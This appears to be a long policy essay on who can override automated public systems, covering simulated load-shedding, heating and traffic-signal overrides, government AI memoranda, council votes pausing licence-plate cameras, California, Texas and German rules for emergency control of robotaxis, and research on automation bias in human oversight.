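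In the simulation, a group of older people stays at the community centre until ten in the evening, but the heating begins to wind down at eight. Staff tell the system that people are still there, and it keeps them warm, using an extra 77 kWh, about 1.1% of the building's energy use. Here, at least, a human report triggers the change, though the simulation assumes that staff make the report and get it right.

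The signals cover a grid of four by four junctions. The fallback takes over when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites passes 60 seconds or buses become too irregular. With the fallback, the 95th percentile of bus irregularity fell from 3.61 to 1.66 minutes. On average, each pedestrian saved 48.2 seconds and each vehicle lost 6.0. Assuming one person per vehicle, the fallback saves time overall if there is more than one pedestrian for every eight vehicles. Many streets near a clinic or a school would meet that condition, but many suburban junctions wouldn't.

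The reported mean wait of 54.6 seconds is hard to reconcile with the design. If pedestrians never face more than 60 seconds of red, someone who arrives at a random moment should wait less than 30 seconds on average at a single crossing. The figure may combine several crossings or include the time before the fallback took over, but Mushkani doesn't explain it.

### Would a better objective have done the same?

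All the benefits in these simulations come from the fallbacks. The simulations did not include residents filing requests, controllers assessing them or boards voting. The results would have been identical if a timer had switched on the fallbacks, so they provide no evidence on whether residents and officials would use their power well.

They also depend on a poor starting point. The original load-shedding program minimises a weighted penalty for cutting people off, and its weights put the protected group at a disadvantage. Different weights would have removed much of the disparity before anyone needed an override. Mushkani also held the total shortfall constant to isolate how the burden was shared, so the unchanged total does not show that greater fairness had no downside.

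The other two problems have similar remedies. The centre's manager could enter the right closing time in the heating schedule, and a traffic engineer could limit pedestrian waits to 60 seconds while leaving the adaptive program running. Mushkani cites a 2023 algorithm by Liu, Mitra and Roorda that accounts for the fairness of delays when setting signals. Building the limit into the program protects people from the start, while an override helps them only after the harm is large enough to measure.

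A more informative experiment would compare four versions of each system: the original policy, the same policy with a built-in fairness limit, the fallback running all the time, and the full scheme with real people making the decisions. If the policy with the fairness limit did as well as the full scheme, a city could put most of its effort into better objectives. If the fallback did best, the city might not need the automated policy at all.

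An override would still be useful in cases nobody foresaw. The community centre may start a dance class on Thursdays, or the utility may move a clinic to another circuit without telling whoever set the weights. An override also matters when an operator knows its objective is unfair and won't change it, a situation that a simulation of a cooperative operator cannot capture.

### Public powers that already exist

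Mushkani cites M-24-10, a US federal memorandum that gave agencies clear internal authority to pause or restrict their AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Under the newer memorandum, an agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if its "high-impact" AI doesn't meet a set of minimum practices, including testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and, where practicable, a fail-safe. The uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact include the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems and the movements of robots and vehicles that could seriously injure people.

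An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing, for instance if compliance would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. This is a real check, but under the memorandum the same officer must also promote the agency's AI goals. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that at least 57 agencies had such an officer by July 2024, and the post survived the change of administration.

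M-25-21 governs federal agencies' own use of AI, so it does not cover systems that cities run in public spaces. It creates no rights for the public, although agencies must offer people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

Canada focuses on controls before a system starts operating. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels by likely impact. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision, and the system needs approval from the head of the department or from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before it can operate. The directive requires monitoring afterwards but does not explicitly give anyone the power to pause a system.

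The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that a June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The government's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have required departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct the system, much as Herrmann recommends.

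The directive would rarely apply to a public-space system in any case, because it covers administrative decisions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as those with the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Refusing a permit is such a decision, but making someone wait longer at a crossing almost certainly isn't, even though it may affect the same person every day.

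City councils have gone furthest in switching off live systems, mostly Flock's licence-plate cameras. In October 2025, councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, unanimously asked the city to turn off its cameras until the council "votes to reinstate or revoke" them (Cambridge Day, *Cambridge wants surveillance tech paused until company addresses fears*, 2025). The city shut off all 16 the next day (Boston 25 News, *Cambridge shuts off Flock Safety automatic license plate readers until further notice*). It later removed them, then learned that Flock's technicians had installed two more based on an old work order (City of Cambridge, 2025).

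Eugene, Oregon, acted nearly as quickly. The Record's *Cities reverse course on automated license plate reader cameras amid privacy concerns* reports that officials disabled 57 cameras there on 14 October, after the council voted to pause them. The council had debated the motion six days earlier. Eugene City Council's *Minutes* (2025) show that one councillor discussed whether the city manager would comply, and noted that the manager does not typically pursue a policy contrary to the council's majority. The word "typically" describes a custom, which is weaker than a duty to comply.

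The council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, may have less success. In August 2026 it voted unanimously to ask for the city's 20 cameras to be removed or covered while officials worked out rules for them, according to GBH's *Flock cameras may not be worth the civil liberties trade-off* (2026). The police had already suspended use of the cameras after a review found that an officer had allegedly tracked her ex-girlfriend. The mayor's spokesperson backed police regulations instead. GBH's *New Bedford City Council wants Flock cameras taken down* (2026) adds that the council could seek a ban by ordinance, which would be slower than a request but harder to ignore.

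New York's city council took another approach in November 2025, passing a package of three bills called the GUARD Act. New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) describes an independent office that will audit, monitor and regulate city agencies' AI and investigate complaints from the public, but it mentions no power to stop a system. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) summarises the bill that creates the office, which would assess tools before agencies use them and run a platform for public comments and questions about each one. New Yorkers would therefore have a clearer place to complain than people in Eugene, although Eugene's cameras were turned off.

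| Arrangement | Systems it covers | Who can halt one | What a resident can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-Override (a proposal) | Electricity, public buildings, traffic signals | Engineers, a municipal controller or a civic board | File a request |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' own AI | The agency, which must discontinue high-impact AI that breaks the rules | Give feedback or appeal against a decision, where appropriate |
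| Canada's directive | Federal administrative decisions | No explicit pause power | Use the existing means of recourse |
| Votes in Cambridge and Eugene | Licence-plate cameras | City officials, after a council vote | Lobby the council |
| New York's GUARD Act | City agencies' AI | No pause power in the council's summary | Complain to the new office |

None of the existing arrangements gives a resident or a standing civic board the power to pause a live system, so Mushkani's third level would be new. The council votes are evidence, though, that an elected body can get a system switched off within days. Such votes work best against something people can see and dislike. Residents can photograph a camera and bring the picture to a meeting, but few would notice the weights in a load-shedding program or attend a meeting about them.

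### Do citizens know enough to intervene?

Engineers have good reason to worry about a board of residents interrupting a power grid, because a mistake during a shortage can black out a whole region, including the people the board wants to protect. But under Mushkani's rules, the board only chooses between two policies, one of which engineers have already tested as a fallback. This takes much less expertise than designing either policy.

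Switching to a fallback is safe only while the fallback suits current conditions. A schedule of rotating power cuts that engineers tested in spring may overload a line in August, and a fixed traffic signal timetable may fail after the city closes a bridge. Engineers should therefore be able to refuse a switch that would be unsafe at the time, provided they publish the reason and say when it will be possible. Without these conditions, an operator could use safety as an excuse never to switch.

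Residents also know things that the engineers don't. The staff at the community centre knew that people were still in the building, but the heating software lacked that information. Residents and officials more often lack the means to act than the knowledge. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats as mistaken the assumption that people who oversee a system have the authority and the means to override it. A civic board that could pass a resolution but had no engineer to carry it out would be in the same position as San Diego's mayor in 2020.

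### Is a public body too slow?

A power shortage may last only an afternoon, and the harm may be done before a board can meet. Levels 2 and 3 are therefore of little use in a single emergency. They suit harm that recurs, such as the same neighbourhood losing power in every heatwave. During the first shortage, people depend on the duty engineers and on whatever fallback the software applies by itself.

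Even Cambridge acted more slowly than its overnight shutdown suggests. Councillors had asked in September for the cameras to be reconsidered before the city deployed them, but the cameras were already running by the October vote. New York was slower still. City & State New York's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) notes that an earlier task force on automated decisions, launched in 2018, took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to publish a report. Its main result was a new algorithms officer post, which the next mayor's administration cut in 2022.

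Delay can also hurt the people a system helps. John Paul Farmer, a former chief technology officer of New York, asked whether the new office's reviews would be fast enough for agencies' needs and flexible enough to allow testing of low-risk tools. A 30-day hold on a useful system raises the same concern. Police have defended the licence-plate cameras, according to Northeastern University's *Amid community pushback, law enforcement defends Flock cameras*, even as more than a dozen Massachusetts municipalities switched them off or ended their contracts. If a stolen car goes unfound during a pause, the board should have to weigh that loss alongside the harm that led to the pause.

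Deadlines would help with both residents' requests and municipal pauses. For example, the controller might have two working days to answer a resident, and a municipal pause might lapse unless the board meets within a week. A city that doesn't have the staff to meet these deadlines would be better off with only the powers it can exercise.

### Who would control the board?

People with free evenings and some knowledge of procedure find it easier to join or lobby a board. Residents of a prosperous street could obtain a hold on a signal plan that sends traffic past their houses, leaving the traffic to pass other people's homes. A majority could also use the power against the people it is meant to protect. The drivers of College Station got their green lights back without such a board, and might have done so sooner with one.

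Mushkani's requirement to cite a monitor partly guards against this, since a board can't act on irritation alone. But it moves the dispute to an earlier stage, when the city decides which groups to designate, what counts as harm and where to set the limits. Vendors have good reason to take part in those decisions. An office without specific audit criteria also has more room to respond to the most vocal people, and Dario Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, criticised the New York bills for leaving such criteria out, City & State New York reports.

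The more groups a city monitors, the more likely it is that at least one will cross the limit by chance. If a city monitors 20 independent groups and each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given month, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The board could then find a reason for a hold in most months. Requiring a group to stay over the limit for several months would rule out many of these chance results, but would also slow the response.

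An elected council is easier to remove than an appointed board, which is a fair argument for leaving long pauses to the council. The board could impose a first pause of 30 days but would need the council's approval to extend it. This would keep a small group from banning a system through repeated pauses, which a 30-day limit alone does not prevent.

### Gaming the triggers

Mushkani acknowledges that real deployments would need protection against perverse incentives and strategic overrides. The simulations do not model cheating, but some methods are easy to infer from the formula. A utility can hide a disparity by overstating how much electricity the designated group wanted, because a larger baseline makes the group's loss look smaller. A group that wants more protection has an incentive to understate its demand. The figures should therefore come from meters, and someone other than the utility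 should be able to check the calculation.

Staff at the community centre might report every evening that people are still in the building, even when it is empty, because doing so is convenient. One extra evening uses 77 kWh, so 120 winter evenings would use 9,240 kWh. An occupancy sensor would detect when the building was empty, and if reports expired at closing time, staff would at least have to repeat the claim each evening.

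Mushkani would keep the limits in the same version-controlled files as the rest of the software, so that every change is recorded. This makes it harder to quietly raise a threshold from 1.2 to 2. The record does not help if only the operator's staff read it, so the public notices should report changes to the limits as well as pauses.

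## Controls over driverless cars for responders, passengers and passers-by

Mushkani's scheme leaves out robotaxis, but lawmakers have specified who may override them, and how quickly, more fully than for most public-space systems. California's rules are particularly detailed. Since July 2026, police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers there have had the right to reach a robotaxi company's staff within 30 seconds and to order its cars out of an area. Passengers have fewer controls, and passers-by have no official ones, although anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it.

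### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in Austin's nightlife district. A Waymo blocked the street in front of an ambulance, whose driver had to look for another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving and that, according to local emergency officials, the car didn't significantly hinder the response. Muller (2026) adds that the officer got in and drove it away manually, without help from a remote Waymo agent.

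In August 2025, a driverless car got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California. Nobody could redirect it, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Cortese was promoting his own bill, so he had reason to pick a bad case.

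San Francisco has had such problems for longer. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a January 2023 letter from the county's transport authority about unplanned stops that blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The authority thought it knew of only a fraction of these stops, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911. In August that year, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of such cases.

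NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety agency, demanded fixes in a letter to developers on 8 July. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars entering active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to signs such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a design that can't cope with a situation even when the system works as intended. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A developer that accepts both points can't treat each blocked ambulance as a separate bug.

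The letter names no company, gives no number of cases and sets no deadline for a fix. Morrison promised to arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions, and warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against any developer that did not address significant safety concerns. No company appears to have published its answer. The agency is also working on national performance standards and new safety guidance, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, but neither was ready when Morrison sent the letter.

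Later in July, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set standard procedures for when driverless cars encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026). San Francisco's leaders supported it (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

### What California's rules require

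California passed a law on emergency access to driverless cars in 2024, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote the requirements into new regulations in April 2026. The table follows the text of California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. These requirements apply from 1 July 2026 to cars and other vehicles under 10,001 pounds.

| Tool | What the company must provide | What the rule leaves open |
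|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Someone who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds, whenever a car is on a public road | How soon the car must move after the call |
| Voice link in the car | An official near the car can reach remote staff within 30 seconds | Whether a firefighter can hear them beside a running pump |
| Remote control | Staff can hold the car still, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs | What happens if the car's software detects an obstacle in the way |
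| Geofencing directive | The company tells its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of the message | When the last car must be out |
| Manual override | If a car has one, police and firefighters can use it and get training | Whether a car must have one at all |

California DMV's press release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) might lead a fire chief to expect more than the regulation requires. It lists access to manual override systems without mentioning that a car may not have one. It also states that cars inside a restricted zone must leave and that no others may enter, but the regulation only requires the company to issue that instruction. In its statement of reasons, California DMV explains that it aligned its definition of an avoidance area with the 2024 law after commenters objected that the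 draft went further. The department can still restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter or stay in a restricted zone.

Fire and police departments have to sign up for geofencing before an emergency. Once a department gives notice that it wants to send geofencing directives, a company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A department that first gives notice during a wildfire might therefore not get the information in time.

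The power also covers only emergencies, which the law defines as sudden and unexpected events that demand immediate action. The empty taxis on Battleview Drive would probably not have qualified as an emergency, so residents of a similar street in California would still have to persuade the company or the state to act.

Police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly paper points out that the rules set no penalty. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and they have no clear way to check whether the company forwarded the notice.

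### The regulator gets finer controls

Until April 2026 the DMV had little more than an on-off switch. It could suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it did so to only two companies, Pony.AI and Cruise. When Cruise's cars began blocking crews in August 2023, the department did not want to ban them all. It had no power to order a smaller fleet, so it persuaded Cruise to halve the number of cars.

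The new regulation lets the department reduce the number of cars in an area, bar cars from particular places, road types or weather, shorten their hours of operation, or require a human in the car. The DMV's press release also mentions speed limits. The department can impose a restriction at once if it finds an imminent hazard, and the company can have the restriction lifted by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem.

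These powers resemble Herrmann's graded interventions, applied to a fleet instead of a single machine. They should make the regulator more willing to act, because a limit on one neighbourhood after dark disrupts a company and its passengers much less than a suspension does. But with these powers, the department may also be tempted to keep adjusting the limits on a fleet that it ought to stop. Cruise had voluntarily cut its fleet less than two months before one of its remaining cars dragged a pedestrian.

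### A house fire, minute by minute

Suppose a kitchen catches fire on a narrow street in California at seven in the evening. The fire department has already signed up for geofencing. The times below are invented and counted from when the dispatcher answers the 911 call.

| Minute | What happens | Tool | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The dispatcher sends an engine, then tells the companies to keep out of four blocks for 90 minutes | Geofencing directive | A busy dispatcher forgets, or gives an address without the size of the area |
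| 1–3 | A company passes the instruction to its cars | Geofencing directive | The company does not receive the message, and the dispatcher does not find out |
| 5 | The engine meets an empty robotaxi that has stopped in the only free lane | The car's own sensors | The software recognises the engine but finds nowhere to pull over |
| 5–6 | A firefighter talks to remote staff through the car | Voice link | Sirens drown out the conversation, and smoke hides the street from the cameras |
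| 6–7 | Staff try to back the car up to the corner | Remote control | The connection drops, or the software treats a hose as an obstacle |
| 7–9 | A firefighter gets in and drives | Manual override | The car has no steering wheel, or nobody on the crew has had the training |
| 9 | The captain asks for a technician, and the crew pulls hose past the car by hand | Help on site | The technician is stuck in the traffic that the fire has caused |
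| 91 | Taxis return while hoses still lie across the road | Extension of the directive | Nobody remembered to extend it |

The first two steps leave little time even when they work. If the dispatcher takes one minute and the company uses its full two, the cars get their instruction at minute 3. A car 400 metres inside the zone, driving at 20 km/h, then needs 72 seconds to get out. That leaves 48 seconds before the engine arrives, and the car may meet it on the way out.

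A department could save a minute by having its software send a directive with every fire call. But many of those calls are false alarms such as burnt toast, and each directive could leave passengers at the edge of the zone, some distance from home. The department could start with a small area and a short duration, and extend both once a crew confirms the fire.

Every tool takes up a firefighter's time after the engine arrives. In the table, the firefighter starts with the voice link, as a cautious procedure might require. If the car has a steering wheel and the crew has been trained, getting into the car first would probably be faster, as it was in Austin.

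A stop button would hardly help in this case, because the robotaxi has already stopped and the crew needs it to move. The crew would want to hold it still only if someone had to work right beside it, or after parking it out of the way.

### The 30-minute penalty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Cortese's bill on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the bill's provisions apply from 1 July 2028. A court can then impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each commercial driverless vehicle that obstructs or interferes with an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official asks the company for a "local incident technician", who comes to the scene and can drive the vehicle away or tow it.

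In the house fire, the captain asks for a technician at minute 9, so the company risks nothing under this provision until minute 39. A furnished room can be fully alight within about five minutes. The Austin case would have fallen well within the limit. The Redwood City case might have too, since the officer took about 30 minutes in total and may not have asked for a technician at the start. A dispatcher left on hold, as one was during San Francisco's power cut, may not legally have made a request.

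To impose the penalty, a city attorney or county counsel also has to sue. The court must consider how serious the interference was and whether it had happened repeatedly, and may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control. The city keeps the money, which gives it some reason to bring a case, but $10,000 may not cover its legal fees. If the same failure left 40 cars blocking an evacuation route, the maximum would be $400,000 and a lawsuit would look more worthwhile.

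Other parts of the law may help a fire crew more. Companies will have to send a technician immediately on request, with a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. They will also have to acknowledge a geofencing directive within two minutes, so the dispatcher would know that the message had arrived, which is unclear at minutes 1 to 3 in the table. Traffic and parking officers will be able to request a technician too, which matters because most blocked lanes don't involve a fire.

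San Francisco may start fining driverless car companies before 2028. A city supervisor proposed the fines in July, after first responders complained about blocked routes and delays, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). The state law leaves cities' other enforcement powers in place.

### The companies' case and the crews' case

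Robotaxi companies can argue that their cars rarely block emergency crews, given how much they drive. According to the California State Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Companies nationwide have reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious. If driverless cars crash less than human drivers do, rules that keep them off the road could lead to more deaths. These totals do not prove that they crash less, because that requires a comparison with human drivers on similar roads. Mileage is also weak evidence of how the cars behave around a fire.

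Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticises an earlier draft of the bill that required one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician on the scene within ten minutes, regardless of geography or traffic. The think tank wanted the state to evaluate the April regulations before adding to them. The ten-minute limit would have been hard to meet on a rural road or during an evacuation, and a company could have satisfied the staffing ratio with people who were slow to answer.

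Legislators dropped both requirements. They also dropped a requirement for an emergency steering wheel in every commercial driverless vehicle, which was in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The DMV now has until July 2028 to set reasonable response times that take account of location, traffic and fleet size. If a vehicle has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to switch it off, move it as directed, or put it in neutral so that a crew can push it. This allows vehicles without a driver's seat, but it makes the crew dependent on the radio link that may have failed in the first place.

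Emergency crews object to interrupting their own work to do a driverless-car company's. Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for California's cities, noted in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to help at the scene, which could leave local crews to resolve the problem. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), McElearney, an Austin Fire Department official, asks for more authority to "take control" of the vehicles. A company representative quoted in the same article points instead to the company's own monitoring systems and safety framework.

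The crews have the stronger case on who should bear the burden, because the company chose to put the car on the street and earns money from it. The companies are right that a fixed travel time is a poor rule. A technician will seldom reach a fire before the engine does, so crews benefit most from cars that stay away, and next most from cars that the crews can drive.

California's new rules require companies to certify that they can answer calls within 30 seconds, and companies must direct their fleets within two minutes. No figures seem to be public showing whether they have met these deadlines for actual calls or directives since July. The state does collect reports on immobilised vehicles, including how long each one stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. From July 2028, companies must also report technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish quarterly summaries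 for each company. Until then, a fire department could log its own calls and compare them with the rule.

### Texas and Germany

Texas began enforcing its own rules on 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. A company that carries people or goods without a human driver now needs state authorisation. The Texas Legislature also requires the company to give the Department of Public Safety a plan for how emergency crews should handle its vehicles. Texas DMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) lists a further requirement for a recording device that investigators can read after a collision.

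This approach depends heavily on how good the plans are and whether crews remember them. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies. California also has each company write a plan, so a firefighter in either state may face a different procedure for each make of car. Lift controls and emergency stop buttons are much more uniform, and Mullin's federal bill is meant to bring about similar consistency.

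Passers-by in Texas can report serious safety concerns about commercial driverless vehicles through a public online form, announced in Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). A report might lead to action against a company, but it won't immediately move a car that is blocking the street.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule. Passengers must also be able to deactivate the vehicle. In both cases, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The authorities also approve the area of operation in advance, so they can exclude unsuitable streets.

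The German law also covers a conflict that the Californian table left open. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and must not carry it out if it would endanger someone. This protects a firefighter behind the car whom the supervisor can't see. But software that mistakes smoke for a person could block a safe order, so a crew would still want a way to move the car by hand. Germany has had far fewer robotaxis on its streets than California, so its rules have been tested less.

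### What passengers can do

A Waymo passenger can use the screen or the app to ask the car to pull over. The car then looks for a suitable place to stop and may drive some distance before it finds one. The passenger can also call the company's support staff, change the destination, or open the door and get out once the car has stopped.

These controls suit someone who feels sick or has left a bag at home, but they're less useful to someone who has fallen asleep or has to get a wheelchair out into moving traffic. Getting out may also be the worst choice when the danger is on the pavement.

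California's regulation requires a way for passengers and remote staff to talk to each other if something endangers the passengers or prevents the car from working normally. It guarantees officials an answer within 30 seconds but doesn't guarantee passengers the same. A passenger in danger who can't reach support can call 911. Dispatchers count as emergency response officials, so they can use the company's emergency line and ask the staff to hold the car or move it. Few passengers are likely to know this, and companies could explain it on the car's screen.

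A geofencing directive can also override a passenger's choice. Someone going home to a street near the fire may find the car won't go there, and the law makes no exception for residents. Keeping them out is usually right, but it could separate a parent from a child who is at home alone. Remote staff should be able to explain why the car has turned round and let the passenger out at a sensible place, where a police officer can decide whether they may walk in.

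### The stop control that everyone has

A robotaxi has to stop for a person in its path, so anyone on the street can stop one by standing in front of it, though no company designed this as a control. It requires no training or password and works on every make of car. Companies can't limit it to people with a good reason, because a car that had to assess people's motives before braking would be far more dangerous.

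In 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They had no vote on the state's permits and no official way to stop a car, and the cones made their objection hard to ignore. But the protest left cars standing in the road, where they could block a bus or an ambulance as easily as a faulty car could.

The same weakness can trap a passenger. In 2024 a woman in San Francisco filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and asked for her phone number. She needed the car to leave, as did the passenger whose car vandals attacked, but it treated the men as pedestrians with the right of way and waited. A human driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or talked to them.

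Anyone can therefore stop the car, but only a few people can make it move. This is a sensible default, because moving a car at the wrong moment can kill someone, while an unnecessary stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes. The default fails when stopping the car creates the danger, and the person who discovers this is often a passenger or an ambulance driver with no authority to move it.

A city could make the open stop official by requiring a button on the outside of the car that anyone could press. Suppose one press in 200 prevented an injury, and each of the other 199 was a mistake or a prank that delayed people by 20 minutes in total. There would then be about 66 hours of delay for each injury prevented, which many people would accept. But counting minutes leaves out what happens during a delay. A passenger who spends one with a hostile stranger at the window might judge the button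 differently.

A more limited button might keep most of the benefit. It could hold a car that is already stationary, for perhaps a minute, and connect whoever pressed it to remote staff. A bystander who noticed a child's foot under a waiting taxi could stop the taxi from moving off while explaining the danger to staff. The button would give little extra power to someone who wants to harass a passenger, since that person can already hold the car by standing in front of it. But it would let them do so out of view of the front cameras, so staff should be able to release the car as soon as they see that the way is clear.

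Moving the car, opening its doors and clearing an area should stay restricted to passengers, trained crews or company staff, depending on the control. But an off-duty nurse who could have moved a Waymo out of an ambulance's way would then have to wait for an officer, and a volunteer firefighter from the next county may not have had the training. Companies also have to check that a directive is genuine, and the time this takes counts towards the two minutes.

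Authorised people can also misuse controls. A police commander could clear robotaxis from streets around a demonstration, making it harder for people to get there or go home. California's law requires the official who issues a directive to set its duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the directive or review it afterwards. A public log, released once the emergency is over, would show residents how officials use the power and wouldn't slow down a fire crew.

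Passers-by who want a driverless car moved can call 911, as the driver stuck behind two motionless Waymos did, and the dispatcher can then call the company. If the car is merely in the way, the call ties up an emergency line. Companies could avoid some of these calls by displaying an ordinary telephone number on the car and having staff answer it. The California State Assembly paper cites a survey in which 51% of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists trusted driverless cars, compared with 72.5% of people who rode in them. Riders probably trusted the cars more to begin with, since they chose the service, but being able to press a button and talk to someone may also have contributed.

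## Testing whether people can use the controls in time

A telephone number on the side of a car is useful only if someone answers it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's line for first responders, mostly on hold. The dispatcher knew about the control and was entitled to use it, but it didn't work in time. Sceptics of human override think people would often fail even with a perfect telephone line.

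### The case against relying on people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase, rather than remove, problems with its human operators. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the others, which tend to be rare and difficult. The operator also has to watch the automation, and people do this badly. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog summary of the paper, quotes Bainbridge's point that even a highly motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when very little is happening. Guards' shifts watching camera screens last much longer than that.

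When something goes wrong, the operator may be out of practice. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and that their physical skills deteriorate without use. Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who connects to a stopped robotaxi has only seconds to do the same.

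People may also accept a machine's wrong decisions or overrule its correct ones. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches 60% of its mistakes and wrongly rejects 1% of its correct decisions will reject nearly 17 correct decisions for every mistake she catches. If she notices this and starts to trust the system, she will make fewer errors overall, but she will also stop catching the system's mistakes, which is what she was hired to do.

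Human input can also cause a violation directly. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after the Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote worker. Every company that answered the senator's questions had said its software would ignore dangerous advice.

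The person closest to the failure may then take the blame, even though other people chose the system, the staffing and the deadline. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Ben Green applies these doubts to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies, some of which restrict fully automated decisions, while others insist on human discretion or require "meaningful" human input. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make a faulty system look acceptable without fixing it. Agencies and vendors can then blame the human in charge when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that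 their form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before they adopt the algorithm.

### What experiments have found

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

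The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The report doesn't give the size of these effects, so a designer can't tell from it how much removing one step from an override would help.

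*Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the output of an AI they knew to be usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. According to the workshop instructions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), one reason is that organisations use an AI only if it is very good at its task, which makes its errors hard to spot. Participants in those workshops spent 20 minutes checking an automated system's marking of exams.

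Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers try to finish many small tasks quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The evidence of bias was much weaker when specialists did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. A count of studies is a crude measure, but it suggests that some laboratory results exaggerate the problem for trained staff.

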